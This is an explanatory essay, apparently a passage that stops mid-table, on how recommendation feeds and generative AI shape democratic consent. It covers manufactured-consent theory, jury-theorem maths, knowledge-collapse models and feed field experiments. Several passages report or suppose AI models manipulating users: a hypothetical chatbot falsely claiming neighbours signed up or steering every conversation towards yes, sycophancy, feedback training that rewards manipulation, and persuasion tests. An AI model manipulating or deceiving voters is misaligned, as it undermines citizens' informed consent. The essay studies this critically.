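# Epistemic collapse and manufactured consent: what recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content do to democratic deliberation

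## What democratic consent requires, and how algorithms enter into it

Democratic governments claim their authority from the consent of the people they govern. Citizens give that consent mainly through elections, and they prepare for elections by reading, listening and arguing. Political theorists call this preparation democratic deliberation, the public exchange of reasons and information through which citizens form and revise judgments before a collective decision. Recommendation algorithms are now part of this exchange because they select and order what each user of a social network or video site sees. So are generative AI models, which answer questions and produce text, images, audio and video, known together as generated content. Researchers disagree about how much these systems damage public reasoning, and about whether the damage could leave voters and institutions unable to check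 people who gain power through AI.

In a hypothetical case, a government proposes a compulsory digital identity card. For six weeks, most voters see the proposal in ranked feeds, and many ask a chatbot whether the card is safe. At the end, 58% support it and parliament passes the law. Whether that support counts as consent depends on facts that no poll records. One is whether voters could easily find the main objections, or whether the platform's owner, who hoped to build the card, had pushed them far down the feed. Another is whether the chatbot gave reasons that voters could check, or whether its operator had told it to steer every conversation towards yes. It also matters whether the thousands of accounts that praised the card belonged to thousands of people or to one contractor.

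### Why deliberation matters to consent

Deliberative theorists think democratic legitimacy requires more than a vote count, which shows what people want on one day. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work on the public sphere shaped the field, held roughly that a law is legitimate when the people it binds could agree to it in a discussion decided by arguments rather than by money, threats or rank. No real election meets this standard, but it can be used to judge real discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin, who designs deliberative polls, gives conditions that are easier to check. Participants need reasonably accurate information, each side's arguments need an answer from the other side, and the major positions in the public need to be represented. Participants should also weigh arguments sincerely and on their merits, whoever offers them. Feeds and chatbots can do the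 most to help or harm the first three conditions.

Some theorists, including Chantal Mouffe, see conflict as central to politics and doubt that discussion will resolve it. Even on their view, fake supporters and hidden evidence would undermine the contest between political opponents.

Consent is also provisional. In Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's definition of deliberative democracy, decisions bind everyone for now but stay open to challenge later. Elections let voters act on such challenges. If the identity card leaks personal data, voters can replace the government that introduced it with one that will repeal it, but only if they learn of the leak, work out who was responsible and have an alternative to vote for. This is an example of democratic correction, the ability of citizens and accountable institutions to notice a misuse of power, judge it, and stop or reverse it. A majority can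 be wrong about the card without democracy breaking down, as long as it can discover the mistake.

### From Lippmann to the propaganda model

The worry that voters act on a second-hand picture of the world is much older than computers. Lippmann (1922), an American journalist, opened *Public Opinion* with a chapter called *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, which describes an island where English, French and German residents lived without a telegraph cable. In mid-September 1914 they gathered to ask the captain of the mail steamer about a murder trial in Paris, and learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. Lippmann thought the modern voter was in much the same position. He argued that democratic theory had grown up around the self-contained rural township, where the "omnicompetent citizen" could know every public matter at first hand. Finance and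 foreign wars lie outside anyone's direct experience. He thought people reported on them badly but could learn to do it better.

The phrase "manufacture of consent" comes from the same book. Lippmann wrote that the process was "capable of great refinements" and that psychological research, combined with modern communication, had changed the practice of democracy (passage in the Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia, *Public Opinion (book)*).

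A quarter of a century later, the public relations adviser Edward Bernays presented the practice as a virtue. *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) describes how to win support by researching the audience, choosing themes that appeal to its motives, and creating events that make news. Bernays called this "the very essence of the democratic process", since free speech includes the freedom to persuade. He added that the average American adult had six years of schooling and that leaders in a crisis often could not wait for the public to understand. He conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. He wanted responsible leaders to outmanoeuvre them, but this gives the public no way to tell responsible leaders from demagogues.

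Bernays liked to say that he had put Lippmann's theory into practice. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, compared the two men's books of the 1920s and concluded that Bernays had reversed Lippmann's argument. On her reading, Lippmann condemned the manufacture of consent and regarded publicity agents as propagandists and censors. Other readers still think he defended manufacturing consent, with qualifications, where it serves the common good.

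Herman and Chomsky, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), took their title from Lippmann's phrase, although, as Jansen points out, they did not otherwise engage with his work. Edward Herman was a professor of finance and Noam Chomsky a linguist. Their "propaganda model" of the American press traces how money and power decide which events become news. It has five filters:

1. Ownership: the main outlets are large, profit-seeking firms with wealthy owners, whose interests some stories threaten.
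2. Advertising: outlets that live on advertising have to please advertisers, and papers that cannot attract them struggle to survive.
3. Sourcing: reporters rely on governments, businesses and approved experts for a cheap, steady supply of news, and fear losing access to them.
4. Flak: complaints, lawsuits and organised campaigns make some stories expensive to run.
5. Anti-communism: a common enemy serves to discredit dissent. Chomsky later argued that the "war on terror" had taken over this role.

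*A Propaganda Model*, the chapter that sets out the filters, describes them as reinforcing one another, and they need no conspiracy to do so. Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* treats this as the book's real advance over earlier media criticism, because it explained how editors and journalists could compromise with elite interests while hardly noticing. Similarly, an engineer who wants only to increase viewing time may change what millions of people read about a law. However, the model concerns how the media behave and does not measure how far audiences believed what they read, a gap that matters just as much for claims about algorithms.

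### Telling persuasion from manufactured consent

Bernays's essay also contains the standard objection to the idea of manufactured consent. Everyone in politics tries to change minds, and voters expect officials to campaign for their own measures. Every campaign selects its facts and appeals to feeling. "Manufactured consent" might then be just the losing side's name for the winning side's campaign. The objection is right that selecting facts and wanting to change minds don't by themselves make consent manufactured. A workable distinction between manufactured and genuine consent has to rest on how the influence operates and what other information the audience could reach.

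*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts to shape opinions. It places the harm in the process, which bypasses a person's rational decision-making, so a trick can wrong someone even when it leaves them with a true belief. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does not separate manipulation from persuasion. Its definition mentions "non-transparent or unfair" influence, but it counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. In its attitude-reversal test, six AI models succeeded at rates between 82.2% and 98.8%, but those rates don't show whether a model used good arguments or tricks. The definition also covers shifts in the opinions of other AI models, so the rates are not an estimate of the effect on voters.

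Three questions distinguish genuine consent from manufactured consent in most cases. First, do the supporters exist and hold the view? Second, did they form it for reasons they could examine, and would they still have been persuaded if they had known who was influencing them and how? Third, could they have found the main opposing facts and arguments with ordinary effort?

| Kind of influence | What happens | In the identity-card case |
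|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Real people change their minds for reasons they can examine, with rival arguments in reach | A minister's advertisement claims that the card will cut fraud, and opponents reply in the same feed |
| Manipulation | The influence exploits a bias or a deception, and would weaken if the person understood it | A chatbot falsely tells an anxious user that all her neighbours have signed up |
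| Manufactured consent through control | Control over what a population sees or believes yields agreement that fair access would not have produced | A platform owner demotes every report of a data leak until after the vote |
| Faked consent | The support does not exist | A contractor runs 5,000 accounts that praise the card |

Faked consent is strictly a form of manufactured consent, but it has its own row because investigators can expose it by checking whether the supporters are real. That check doesn't reveal control over a channel. One kind can also lead to another. Fake accounts create a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people hold a view, and real voters may then adopt the view because it looks popular.

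Emotion alone does not make influence manipulative. A photograph of someone harmed by a policy can be a good reason to oppose it. The test does not require bad intent either, since the editors in Herman and Chomsky's account had none. Access is the test's weak point, because people will disagree about how much effort counts as ordinary, and nobody can observe what a particular voter would have thought with better information. Researchers can estimate the effect of that information on a group by giving it to a randomly chosen half and comparing the two halves.

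### Epistemic collapse as the end of a scale

Deliberation also needs some shared way of settling facts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "epistemic infrastructure" for the institutions and practices through which societies establish facts, communicate decisions and resolve disagreements. Epistemic decline is damage to that infrastructure, and epistemic collapse is the extreme case, in which a society no longer has any widely accepted way to settle the facts it needs for common decisions.

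Suppose the identity card goes to a referendum and the result is close. If false stories about stuffed ballot boxes spread widely, that is misinformation, and a recount can still settle the matter. If the two camps detest each other, that is polarization, but both may still accept the recount. Many people may distrust the election office, perhaps with good reason, and still accept a court's ruling. Collapse would mean that no recount, court, newspaper or foreign observer could produce a finding that enough people on both sides would accept. Misinformation, polarization and distrust can each push a society toward collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that the quantity of synthetic content is not a sufficient measure of harm, because the consequences depend on audiences, distribution, verification and how institutions respond.

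Writers use "epistemic collapse" and related terms loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" as one risk. Its description of that risk combines personalised misinformation, filter bubbles and weakened social cohesion, so an expert who rates it highly might be worried about any of them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses "epistemic collapse" for what an earlier author named knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) uses it for a mathematical state in which people and models that learn from each other decline together. These conditions differ from an inability to settle facts. For example, a society whose members all read the same few machine-written summaries might easily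 agree on something false.

### How a feed ranks and how a chatbot writes

Many feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. In simplified form, the software computes a score for each post and each user:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Software estimates the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights. The numbers below are invented.

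| | Weight | Post A: a plain account of what the card will cost | Post B: an angry claim that the state wants your data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Share | 5 | 2% | 1% |
| Score | | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Post A scores 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.28 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.59. The angry post, B, ranks first because this user is more likely to reply to it, although they are twice as likely to like or share the plain one. A reply counts the same whether it praises the post or corrects it. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, post A scores 0.19 and post B 0.14, so the order flips for this user and for everyone with similar habits. The formula has no term for truth or balance, though a company can add one. Only field experiments can show how much such a reordering changes anybody's politics.

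A chatbot, by contrast, runs on a large language model, which takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which teaches it how writing usually continues. Further training then makes some kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones people prefer. The company that runs the chatbot can also place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, which users usually can't see. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore answer the identity-card question differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training on human feedback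 may reward models for manipulating users, and studies have found that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive.

### Three mechanisms and one loop

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) names three main mechanisms by which AI can cause society-wide epistemic decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops.

Persuasion and manipulation include both deliberate political misuse and unplanned harm, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is uncertain how far the power to persuade will grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed evidence on personalisation, which many people expect to be decisive. Some studies show gains of about three percentage points, while others show little or no effect.

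Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates assisted from automated offloading by how much the user takes part in forming the belief. A voter who asks for the best arguments about the identity card and then weighs them is using assisted offloading. One who asks whether to support the card and adopts the answer has moved towards automated offloading. The effect may be limited to that opinion or spread to related beliefs. Citizens have always borrowed judgments from parties, newspapers and friends, so Yang and colleagues' claim that AI makes offloading qualitatively different needs separate evidence.

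AI output influences what people think and write, and developers then train new models on that writing, which creates a feedback loop. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) formally describes how small errors can grow when this loop is strong enough, even if nobody acts in bad faith. *Narrowing the Horizon* notes that training that makes answers more accurate and less toxic may also make them more alike, and that this similarity becomes a problem when it reduces the range of views people encounter.

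Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another, but they also think AI could become an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, though not by default. Forethought, a research group, sees huge potential for AI to help people track what is true, and it distinguishes unintended harm from deliberate disruption. *beware epistemic collapse*, a forum post about superintelligence, grants that the overall effect may be positive but argues that optimists underestimate the turbulence along the way.

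*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, extends the concern from what citizens believe to how institutions work. It treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information through votes, petitions, lawsuits, protests and public comments. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies sort these inputs and make decisions. In the feedback stage, institutions publish their decisions and reasons, which citizens use to judge, object and take part again. Inputs have to affect decisions, and citizens have to understand the explanations well enough to contest them.

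AI can weaken these links even when every individual output is harmless. Officials who read public comments have long taken a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the subject. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that once most people draft such letters with AI, fluency is no longer evidence of either, even though nobody has cheated. They place seven failure modes around the loop. They acknowledge that its three stages are a simplification and that governments already listened more to the organised and the rich. The loop helps locate damage. For example, citizens may reason well about the identity card while the ministry ignores them or hides its reasons. A ministry with poor input can also repair some of it, for instance by polling a random sample instead of counting letters.

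### How to read the measurements

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments, which report some of their results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If support for the card rises from 50% to 53%, that is a rise of three percentage points, or 6% of its starting level. A message's effect on the people who see it is larger than its effect on an election. If one voter in ten sees the message, a three-point rise among those voters is a 0.3-point rise overall.

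Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. They often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation of that gap is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a change of two points. On the usual bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

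A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Suppose 1,000 people see a message and 1,000 do not, and support is 53% in one group and 50% in the other. The interval for the difference is about −1.4 to +7.4 points. It includes zero, so the study has neither established an effect nor ruled out a large one. With 10,000 people in each group, the same difference would have an interval of about 1.6 to 4.4 points.

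Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. Without it, a team could test twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect. If the treatment had no effect and the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 64%. A filed plan lets readers see which results the team set out to test and which it found later. Preregistration does not correct for a small sample or an artificial setting unlike a real campaign.

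## Formal models of how collective judgment can fail

An experiment can show that a feed or a chatbot changed some people's opinions. Whether that change makes a majority more likely to decide wrongly depends on how individual judgments combine, a problem mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century. Their models leave out most of political life, but they show which conditions a reliable majority depends on, and therefore what researchers should measure.

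### The jury theorem and correlated error

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the jury theorem, now the best-known result on majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes how it applies to a majority vote between two options when voters meet two conditions. The competence condition is that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. The independence condition is that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A group that meets both conditions is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, as the question of whether the identity card's database is secure does. There may be no right answer to whether the card is worth the loss of privacy.

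Suppose 101 voters judge whether the database is secure, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The chance of exactly k right votes is

P(k) = C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. Adding up this formula for every k from 51 to 101 gives 97.9%. A crowd of mediocre judges is almost always right because most of their errors cancel out.

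Now suppose that 30 of the 101 take their answer from the same chatbot, which is also right 60% of the time. The other 71 still judge independently.

- If the chatbot is right (probability 0.6), the majority already has 30 right votes and needs only 21 more from the other 71. The chance of that is above 99.99%.
- If the chatbot is wrong (probability 0.4), the majority needs 51 right votes from the other 71, who on average supply 42.6. The exact binomial chance is 2.6%.

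The majority is now right 61% of the time overall (0.6 × 1.000 + 0.4 × 0.026 = 0.610), barely more often than a single voter.

Each voter in this example is still right 60% of the time, and the expected number of right votes is still 60.6. Only the spread around that number has changed.

| The 101 voters | Expected right votes | Standard deviation | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
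| All judge independently, each right 60% of the time | 60.6 | 4.9 | 97.9% |
| 30 of them toss a coin instead | 57.6 | 5.0 | about 92% |
| 10 follow one source that is right 60% of the time | 60.6 | 6.8 | about 92% |
| 30 follow one source that is right 60% of the time | 60.6 | 15.3 | 61.0% |
| 30 follow one source that is right 90% of the time | 69.6 | 9.9 | 90.3% |

When thirty people vote by tossing a coin, about half still choose the right answer, so the majority loses only three votes on average. If they all follow a mistaken source instead, all thirty choose the wrong one. Correlated error therefore does more harm than ignorance, and ten people who share a source do roughly as much damage as thirty who guess.

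A bigger electorate does not always solve the problem. When the source is wrong, everyone who follows it votes wrong, while in a very large electorate about 60% of those who judge for themselves vote right. If more than a sixth of voters follow the source, right votes fall below half of the total, and even a million voters will be wrong almost every time the source is.

Real voters have never been fully independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can err but still do better than small groups. Kaniovski (2008) shows that positive correlation between votes lowers a jury's competence and negative correlation raises it. He also finds that adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it worse until it reaches a certain size. The worry about AI is therefore that it could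 make voters less independent than they already are. To test this, researchers could ask users and non-users of a chatbot factual questions with known answers, and compare how often people within each group give the same wrong answer. If users' mistakes were as scattered as non-users', the jury theorem would give no reason for concern, even if users knew no more than before.

A shared source that is more accurate than the people who follow it can still make the majority less accurate. In the last row of the table, the 30 followers go from being right 60% of the time to 90%, but the majority falls from 97.9% to 90.3%. The source would have to be right about 98% of the time for the majority to match its original accuracy. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes a similar paradox, in which the theorem can fail even when an opinion leader is reliable.

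The reply is much stronger on questions that voters find hard, such as technical matters, where a good shared source improves the decision. If each voter were right only 52% of the time, 101 independent voters would reach the right answer by majority vote about 66% of the time. If 30 of them instead followed the shared source that is right 90% of the time, the figure would rise to about 90%.

### Personal advice and the supply of general knowledge

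The jury theorem takes each voter's competence as given. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to competence when people can get good advice without learning. All three are at MIT, and their working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

In their model, each generation makes two estimates. One concerns general knowledge that everybody needs, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. The other concerns a person's own situation, such as her symptoms or tolerance for risk. Knowing one's own situation has no value without general knowledge, just as a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease may be unable to treat the patient.

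People produce general knowledge mostly as a by-product of learning for their own purposes. Someone who reads about investing to manage her savings learns about both her own needs and financial markets. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gets a working system, and may then post the fix on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, where it mainly helps others. The private reward comes from personal knowledge, because each contribution to general knowledge is too small to make the effort worthwhile for the contributor.

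The stock also goes out of date as new diseases and new financial products appear. The model measures it by X, the precision of the best public estimate, and updates it each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ × I × e) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is the general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes.

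In the model, AI advises people on the personal half. Its advice makes further effort less worthwhile, because a person who already has a fairly good answer gains little by working out a slightly better one. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because facts about one's own case are more useful to someone who understands the background. Accurate personal advice therefore improves people's decisions but leads them to learn less. They lose nothing at first, but their effort adds less to shared general knowledge, so the next generation inherits less, has less reason to learn, and contributes less in turn.

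Whether this decline feeds on itself depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, because when the stock is small, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks with the square of the stock, while the reward for effort shrinks with its square root. If a small stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to 25% of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to 50%, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, actual effort falls to about 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking.

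When the elasticity is above 4, a society's general knowledge can either settle at a high level or fall to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the knowledge-collapse steady state. The outcome depends on whether the society's starting stock of knowledge is above a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. At a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge outcome disappears, and long-run knowledge drops abruptly to zero whatever the starting stock. When the elasticity is below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still reduces the long-run stock.

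Welfare peaks at an intermediate accuracy because, once advice is good, further improvement adds little to anyone's decisions, while general knowledge becomes scarcer and each further loss of it hurts more. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could respond by adding noise to the AI's recommendations. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. A government seems unlikely to order medical software to give worse advice, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, considers the remedy politically infeasible.

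Better pooling of human knowledge is a more attractive response. If more people share what they learn, each hour of study adds more to the common stock, and a larger stock makes everyone's study more rewarding. In the model this always raises welfare. It also raises the accuracy that society can tolerate before collapse, though slowly, since making a very large pool ten times larger raises tolerable accuracy by only about the same amount each time. But Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised local aggregators with a single global one worsens learning about at least one subject. The jury theorem points to a similar risk, because everyone who draws on a single pool shares its errors.

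The prediction of total collapse assumes that effort is highly elastic and that AI creates no general knowledge of its own. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity, and also disputes the second assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI adds new knowledge in each period, as it can in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, although accurate personal advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and that old and young never overlap. Older people who teach regardless of the reward would provide a steady inflow of knowledge, which would also keep the stock above zero. The complete disappearance of general knowledge is therefore the model's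 least robust prediction, less robust than the prediction that society ends up with a smaller stock than it would otherwise have.

Some evidence is consistent with effort being crowded out. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking the site's decline to generative AI, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, because the missing ones may have repeated old questions. A more direct test would give a random half of a group better personal advice, then compare how much general material the two halves learned and shared. If their effort hardly differed, the trap would lose its main support.

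The model also fits medicine and investing better than voting. A single vote rarely decides an election, so people personally gain little from learning about politics, even without AI. The model applies to democracy indirectly, because people learn much of what they know about taxes, hospitals or data security while sorting out their own affairs, and they use that knowledge when they vote.

### Cheap answers from the centre

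Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers introduced the term "knowledge collapse" in his 2024 paper *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. In his model, the full range of knowledge stays available without anyone working to maintain it, but people stop seeking out the less common parts.

His premise is that language models tend to answer from the centre of the distribution they learned from. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer isn't made up, but it omits other schools of economic thought. Suppose opinions on a question form a bell curve, and a model returns only those within one standard deviation of the mean. It leaves out about 32% of opinions, and the standard deviation of the rest is about 54% of the original. If a later model learns from those answers and trims them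 the same way, the range narrows again.

In Peterson's model, people can learn through traditional methods, which draw on the full range of knowledge at full price, or through an AI-assisted process that costs less. People can seek out unusual sources when they think it worthwhile, whereas a language model cannot choose its training data. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on AI-generated content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. That ratio depends on the simulation's assumptions and is not a forecast.

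The result depends on people undervaluing what they do not see. Readers might look further if they knew that an answer left out a third of informed opinion, but those who have only seen the central answer have little reason to suspect that anything is missing. This is why Peterson's definition includes a decline in the perceived value of looking further. Researchers could test this by following people who switch to AI answers and recording whether they consult specialist or dissenting sources less often, and whether they still know that such sources exist. If AI summaries led people to explore more widely, that would count against the model.

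*Narrowing the Horizon* brings Peterson's argument closer to politics. What people consider important depends partly on which subjects they hear about most, and this shapes the political agenda. If a few models become the main sources of knowledge, the companies behind them gain influence over which topics reach voters.

### Many sources, and people who adapt

Voters consult many sources, which should protect them because, by the jury theorem, mistakes from unrelated sources tend to cancel. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) extends this point to AI. But the protection depends on the sources making different errors, which adding more sources does not guarantee. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts.

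An article written by a person isn't necessarily a separate source either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article because she wrote it, but the list came from the model. A voter who checks a chatbot's claim against that kind of article has consulted the same source twice. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that much the same happened when writers relied on Google's top results, but AI makes derivative articles far cheaper to produce. The many-sources reply therefore holds to the extent that someone along the chain still gathers information independently.

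The other reply is that people adapt when a tool fails them. The relevant theory starts from Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning by trial and error, yet a population that can copy may end up no better off on average, because copied information goes out of date when too few people check it against the world. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained, but it disappeared once people could override the AI by learning for themselves when copying failed.

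How well adaptation works depends on whether people notice the failure. A programmer finds out within minutes that suggested code does not run, but a voter who believed a chatbot's claim that the identity card was secure may not find out until a leak years later, and may never connect the leak with that answer. Adaptation should therefore protect private decisions better than political ones, and should work best in politics where journalists, auditors or opposition parties expose failures. An experiment could tell some voters when an AI answer had proved wrong and measure how far they then returned to checking for themselves.

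### Elites who can buy opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) adds an actor that the models so far lack, a governing elite that wants a particular outcome and can pay to change public opinion. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies and needs majority support to enact it, but its preference may flip in the next period. Moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much. The model allows the elite to be benevolent or selfish and does not specify how it persuades people.

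A small example with invented numbers illustrates the main result. Winning is worth 1 to the elite in each of two periods, and moving a share x of the public costs 10x². At present 80% of people support the policy the elite prefers, but the elite has an even chance of wanting the opposite in the second period. If it waits, it may later have to move 30% of the public at a cost of 0.9, for an expected cost of 0.45. It could instead spend 0.1 now to lower support to 70%. The later move would then cost 0.4, or 0.2 in expectation, for an expected total of 0.3. The elite therefore does best by weakening support for a policy it currently favours, because a more evenly divided public costs less to move to either side.

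Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position never moves opinion further from an even split, and that once opinion reaches 50–50, it stays there. When persuasion costs less, intervening is worthwhile in more cases. With the numbers above, an elite that starts with 90% support does best to leave opinion alone, but if persuasion cost a tenth as much, it would bring support down to about 77%. Polarization here means only that opinion is evenly divided, which is distinct from affective polarization.

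The first elite's best strategy can change if a rival elite with opposite preferences governs in the next period. The rival could easily win over an evenly divided public, so the first elite may prefer to build a majority too large to be worth overturning. If shifting a share x of the public costs 10x², reversing a majority of 82% costs the rival as much as winning is worth, so a majority of that size is safe. Rivalry can therefore preserve broad agreement, although each side is only protecting its own policy.

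This restraint depends on persuasion being expensive. If the cost falls to 4x², only unanimity is safe, and if it falls further, the rival can profitably overturn any majority. In Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations, large majorities can also last when persuasion is costly, but when it is very cheap, neither elite can deter the other and both push opinion towards an even split. Party competition may therefore offer less protection as persuasion technology improves.

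These results assume that a ruling elite can move opinion in either direction at a predictable cost, and that only the elite in power persuades. Citizens in the model never resent or punish the manipulation. Chatbot experiments measure how far messages shift individuals, which doesn't establish the cost of moving a whole electorate. The clearest confirmation of the single-elite model would be a dominant government or platform owner deliberately eroding its own large majority on an issue where it might later change course. Evidence against that model would be rulers using low-cost control of information to build near-unanimous support and then keeping it. The two-elite version would gain support if falling persuasion costs brought narrower majorities that flipped more often when power changed hands.

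## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

The elites in Kunievsky's model can shift public opinion as much as they are willing to pay for. Researchers can measure how much a real feed shifts users' opinions by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of it and surveying them all some weeks later.

Ranking affects which posts get attention. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts in rotated order. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would select it by about 40%, though few participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position did not affect how trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Testing whether these shifts in attention change people's opinions requires a longer experiment on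 feeds they actually use.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the US presidential election. The first results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers detected no change in users' political attitudes, affective polarization or political knowledge.

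In another experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Participants saw far less political news, but their attitudes and polarization again did not detectably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

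These experiments had thousands of participants each, so small samples don't explain the null results. They strengthened the case of researchers who thought claims in the public debate went beyond the evidence. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common misperceptions, including that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization.

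A dispute followed over what the chronological feed had been compared with. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its systems around the election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news in the algorithmic feed. Part of the experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that spread less untrustworthy news than usual. This matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, which might not hold in an ordinary month. The result on attitudes is also narrower, because an algorithm without those changes might have differed more from the chronological feed. The criticism applies less to the other two experiments. Meta's changes reached both their treatment and control groups, so the comparison between groups remains fair, although it describes an unusual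 period.

All three experiments also took away part of the feed from people who had already used these platforms, often for years. If the feed had changed those people's views long before 2020, three months without part of it might not change them back.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching users to the algorithmic feed and switching them away from it. In 2023 every user of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological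 one.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Participants earned $2.50 for staying with the assigned feed and completing the final survey, which 4,965 people completed. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. The experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among people who had started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among those who had started on the algorithmic feed.

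| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
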